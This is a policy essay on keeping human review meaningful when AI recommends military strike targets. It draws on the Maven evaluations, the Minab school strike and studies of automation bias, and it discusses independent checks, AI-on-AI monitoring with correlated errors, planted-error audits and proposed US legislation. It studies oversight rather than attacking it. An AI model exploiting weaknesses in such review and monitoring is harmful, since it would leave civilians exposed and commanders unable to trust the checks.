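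Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found in 2020 that showing people a model's confidence figures helped them judge when to trust it but didn't make their final decisions more accurate. They suggested that for accuracy to improve, the person also has to know something the model doesn't. A low confidence figure is much more useful to an analyst who can order a new image than to one who can only re-examine the old one.

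The accuracy figure shown to an analyst also has to match the conditions in which the system is being used. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in Army evaluations, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and that its accuracy on tanks fell to 30 percent in snow. An analyst who saw "60 percent" on the screen while looking for tanks in snow would trust the system far too much. The public results date from 2024, and Kane and Chaudhry note that nobody outside the programme can say whether the gap has since closed.

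A model's confidence score does not measure the age of its data. A model may correctly assign 95 percent confidence that a photograph shows a barracks, even though the photograph is seven years old and the building is now a clinic. The screen should therefore show the date of the newest image and, separately, the date when someone last confirmed what the building is used for. The date of the last administrative renewal isn't enough, since staff had repeatedly renewed the entry for the school in Minab. The evidence for showing these dates comes more from accidents like that one than from experiments.

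Reviewers could also see the best evidence for a rival interpretation, such as that a supposed depot is a school. Palod and colleagues' small experiment with arguments for and against an answer offers some tentative support for this. Rival interpretations take time to read, so one serious alternative will often be more useful than ten.

### Making approval harder

People often ignore warnings. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49 to 96 percent of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were probably sensible, because the software also warned about trivial risks. But after hundreds of pointless warnings, a doctor may dismiss an important one. Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old data before the Minab strike.

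A stronger measure is to block approval until someone has rechecked the stale data. Brian Strom and colleagues tested a similar block with 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals. The software made it very hard to prescribe an antibiotic together with the blood thinner warfarin, a combination that can cause dangerous bleeding. Clinicians dropped the order 57 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent under the hospitals' standard practice. But the researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs.

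A block on strikes until a recheck is done would need an exception for emergencies. If the officer who wants the strike can grant the exception, the block is only another warning that the officer can override. Someone outside that officer's team should have to agree to the exception and record why the recheck can't wait.

The rechecks would also take up a lot of the reviewers' day. If 150 of the 1,000 files are stale and each recheck takes half an hour, the rechecks use 75 of the headquarters' 240 working hours and cut the time for ordinary review from 14.4 to 9.9 minutes per file. Refreshing old entries before a war would avoid much of this rechecking.

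Requiring a written reason only for refusals makes approval the easier choice. A tired reviewer with forty files left can clear a doubtful one with a click or spend ten minutes justifying a refusal. Requiring a reason for approvals too removes that advantage. There is some evidence that having to answer for a decision helps. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer automation-bias errors when held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

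Writing reasons for 1,000 decisions would take almost 17 hours at a minute per file, about 7 percent of the time available. Reviewers would also soon start copying phrases such as "meets criteria". A more useful form would require them to name a source, other than the recommendation, that shows the target is military, and to state how old that source is. Software could record which images the reviewer opened, so that an auditor could compare them with the stated reason.

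### A second check with different evidence

The invented example shows why the second reviewer needs separate data. If the first reviewer works from the target file, the second could start from a recent satellite image and a public map, without seeing the file's label or the first reviewer's decision. The second reviewer could then notice that the site labeled as a depot has a playground.

Two independent reviews can also be used to estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose one reviewer finds six wrong recommendations, the other finds five, and three appear on both lists. The second reviewer found three of the first reviewer's six, which suggests that the second reviewer catches about half of all errors. Five errors would then be about half the total, so there are roughly ten. Together the reviewers found eight, so they missed about two. Biologists use the same method to estimate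 how many fish are in a lake.

The estimate is accurate only if the reviewers find errors independently. Two reviewers who rely on the same record will tend to find the same easy errors and miss the same hard ones, so their lists will overlap heavily and the estimate will be too low. An organisation could mistake that overlap for evidence of excellent work.

Separate data is hard to collect. A second satellite image may not be available for hours, or may show only cloud. Two sources can also share an origin. If the labels on a map and in a target file both came from the same old survey, comparing them will not reveal an error in that survey.

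### Can a second AI do the checking?

A second AI could check every file in minutes, but it faces the same problem of shared errors. Ordinary software has this problem too. In an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, 27 programmers separately wrote programs to the same specification. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million test cases and found that different programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have by chance, because the programmers had trouble with the same parts of the problem.

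Language models have more in common than those programmers, since developers train them on much of the same text. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

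Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and that a second AI catches 80 percent of the errors it doesn't share with the first but also flags 5 percent of sound recommendations.

| | No shared errors | Six of the ten errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations flagged | 8 | 3.2 |
| Sound recommendations flagged | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| Total flagged | 57.5 | 52.7 |
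| Wrong recommendations missed | 2 | 6.8 |

The reviewers would receive a little over fifty flagged files whether the checker missed two errors or seven, so they could hardly tell which from the number of flags. To find out, they would have to examine some of the files it passed.

A checker's errors are more likely to be independent of the original ones if it uses different sources and does a different task. Asking a second model whether it agrees with the target file makes it more likely to repeat any mistake in the file. It would be better to give the model recent images and public records, but not the file, and ask it to describe who uses the building. Conventional software can be even more useful for narrow checks. A program that compares coordinates with a list of schools doesn't make a language model's typical errors, although it will miss any school that isn't on the list.

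Even with a good checker, people have to investigate its flags, sample what it passes and add information that neither system has. They also have to decide whether a lawful strike is wise. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) describes how British targeting doctrine gives this question to a policy adviser, while a legal adviser considers whether the strike would be lawful. A lawful strike might still split a coalition or turn a community against the force it has been helping. Summers wants allied governments to agree on which judgements should remain human before these systems are fully integrated.

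### What the organisation has to provide

A cap on workload prevents even a well-designed review from becoming a quick glance as the number of files grows. If each file needs at least 15 minutes, a reviewer can handle at most 48 in a 12-hour shift, and the team of twenty can handle 960. At 5,000 files a day, the headquarters would need about 105 reviewers or have to leave most of the recommendations unused.

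American medical laboratories have worked under a legal limit on the pace of human review for decades. After reports that overworked staff were missing signs of cervical cancer, a 1988 law led to a limit of 100 slides per person per day, spread over at least eight hours. Laboratories must also re-examine at least a tenth of the cases that staff judged normal. These rules show that a regulator can limit the pace of review in work where lives depend on it, though they don't prove that caps reduce errors.

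Planted errors can show whether reviewers are paying attention. Airports insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage for this purpose. The method may also keep reviewers alert, because people are worse at finding things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers who searched images for a tool missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. A good targeting system would make few errors, so its reviewers would also be looking for something rare.

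A headquarters might plant 20 errors among 1,000 files. If reviewers caught 12, their measured catch rate would be 60 percent, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be between about 36 and 81 percent. Judging a team would take weeks of results, and judging an individual would take longer. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, such as an old label on a converted building. The system must also make it impossible for a planted target to reach the people who carry out strikes.

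Training can expose people to automation failures before they encounter one at work. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey gave 24 people an automated aid for diagnosing faults in a simulated control system. Those who had seen the aid fail during practice later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. A targeting team would need exercises in which the software presents wrong advice as certain. These exercises would take time away from other training, and staff would need new ones whenever an update changed how the software fails.

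Updates may come often because the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt new frontier models, the most capable ones available, within 30 days of release. Kane and Chaudhry want independent centres to repeat their tests with each new version and measure how carefully operators check the model's output when working at the pace of real operations. Staff for this work are scarce, and the Pentagon's main office for operational testing lost roughly half its people in 2025.

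Reviewers who find an error must also be able to stop the action. At Tenerife airport in 1977, the flight engineer of a KLM jumbo jet asked whether another aircraft was still on the runway. The captain dismissed the question and continued the take-off, and 583 people died in the collision. Airlines have since trained junior crew to challenge captains, and captains to listen. In a military headquarters, when a reviewer refuses to clear a target, the strike should wait until someone has answered the reviewer's doubt with evidence. Commanders also shouldn't rate reviewers by how many targets they clear. These rules will delay some sound strikes. Marijan's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* similarly argues that operators need institutional support as well as time, training and authority.

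### Why an override rate isn't enough

Organisations can easily count how often reviewers reject the software's advice, so they may be tempted to treat that number as proof of oversight. Suppose three units each receive 1,000 recommendations and reject 20.

| Unit | Wrong recommendations received | Wrong ones rejected | Sound ones rejected | Wrong ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
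| B | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Units A, B and C all have an override rate of 2 percent. Unit A's review is perfect, unit B misses four errors in five, and unit C would do better if it approved everything. Setting a target for the override rate would make matters worse, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting files at random.

The rate is still worth recording. If it falls from 4 percent to almost zero in a month when the number of files has tripled, a commander should find out why. The software may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped looking. To tell which, the organisation needs to test whether reviewers catch planted errors and carefully recheck a sample of approved files.

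Auditing a sample of approvals is better for measuring errors than for preventing them. If five errors get through each day and auditors re-examine a tenth of the approvals, the sample will contain only about one error every two days. Over a month, that adds up to about 15, enough to show what kinds of mistake reviewers are missing. But the auditors will recognise those errors only if they have better information or more time than the original reviewers had.

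### Review after a strike

Errors that caused harm are often the most informative. In *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should trigger a temporary suspension of the AI system in comparable missions, an independent review, and a public account of the system's part in the strike. The idea comes from software engineering, where some teams stop releasing new features once a service has failed more than an agreed amount.

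This would have forced the Pentagon to examine Maven soon after Minab. But suspending a tool might not make the next strike safer, because analysts would return to older methods, which also fail and might use the same out-of-date database. A narrower suspension might work better. For example, after a strike based on an old label, commanders could halt all strikes based on labels of similar age, whether or not AI recommended them.

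An independent reviewer needs a record of what people saw and did at the time. Marijan wants operators, commanders and legal advisers to document their decisions in a form that outsiders can check. The case of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who died in an American strike in Iraq in 2024, shows why this is needed. A joint investigation by The Independent and Airwars identified him as the first publicly known victim of an airstrike in which officials have acknowledged AI-assisted targeting.

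Human review also requires people to do it, but the Pentagon has cut most of its civilian-harm staff. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found the department had started shutting down the staff's programme despite being legally required to maintain it.

### Can a force at war afford to slow down?

Most of these measures take time, and delay can also kill people. Soldiers under fire may die while a reviewer waits for a second image, and a missile launcher may fire and move before anyone confirms what it is. Commanders also worry about falling behind an enemy that checks less. In April, Hegseth told senators, "We absolutely have to stay ahead," and named targeting cycles among the areas where AI offers an advantage (Good Morning America, 2026).

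This is a good argument against giving every decision the same lengthy review, but a weaker one against review in general, because a force can review decisions more closely when the stakes are higher or the result can't be undone. Sending a drone to take another look at a building needs very little review, while an attack on a building in a town needs a lot, particularly if the target isn't about to move.

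Suppose 100 of the hypothetical headquarters' 1,000 recommendations are for strikes near civilians. If reviewers spend an hour on each of those, the same staff can still spend 9.3 minutes on each of the other 900. The most dangerous recommendations then get about four times as much review time as before, and the others lose about a third of theirs.

Medicine offers some evidence that concentrating human review on the riskiest cases can work. In a Swedish breast screening trial, first reported by Kristina Lång and colleagues in 2023, an AI system scored the scans of about 40,000 women for cancer risk. One radiologist read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest scores. In a comparison group of similar size, two radiologists read every scan. The AI group had 44 percent fewer readings, and radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in the other group. The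 AI also marked suspicious areas on the scans, so the sorting alone may not explain the higher detection rate.

A file wrongly sorted as routine gets too little attention. A school that a database lists as a depot might look like a routine military target. Sorting should therefore use facts that don't depend on the label, such as how close the building is to homes and how old the latest image is.

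People have no time for this kind of sorting when missiles are incoming, so they have to rely on testing and on limits they set beforehand. Kane and Chaudhry argue that careful testing can also help a force adopt AI faster, because operators tend to bypass systems they don't trust.

### The proposals before Congress

At a hearing on 16 September 2026 of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, witnesses warned that human approval may not ensure control. The five witnesses included researchers and representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026). The hearing record contains a Red Cross submission to the United Nations. Hudson cites the submission's recommendations that armed forces review operations afterwards, and retest or suspend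 an AI system when doubts arise about its reliability, safety or legality.

The commission can't pass legislation, but members of Congress had already introduced bills that would turn some of these ideas into law. Just Security compares the Senate proposals, which include these:

- Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would send uncertain or unusual outputs to a person for additional review.
- Elissa Slotkin's would require proof that an AI system used for force makes no more errors than trained human operators.
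- Adam Schiff's would require tests in realistic conditions with civilians present, including tests of how people and software work together.
- Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton's would have the Pentagon study when AI improves or weakens its staff's abilities.

Gillibrand's rule would help only when the software detects that its output is uncertain, which it may not do if the data is clear but old. Slotkin's rule is a sensible minimum, but a system could meet it and still lead operators to approve errors they would have caught on their own. Schiff's tests could reveal this problem. According to Just Security, the bills leave open how much time, information and independence a reviewer needs.

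The annual defence bill is the most likely way for any of this to become law. The House version would have the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI that supports planning, target development and the choice of weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This would extend policy that has mostly concerned weapons to decision support. The version a Senate committee approved in June emphasises human judgement but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

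A separate House bill comes closest to requiring an independent check. Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced it in July. For five years, commanders would have to verify any AI-generated target against a source that doesn't use AI, except in missile defence, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

This rule could catch an object that image-recognition software had misidentified. It might not have saved the school in Minab, because the error was in the official target database, which was a non-AI source. A commander could have complied with the rule by checking Maven's recommendation against the database and finding that they matched. To close that gap, the bill would have to require evidence that didn't come from the same record as the recommendation, such as a recent image of the building.
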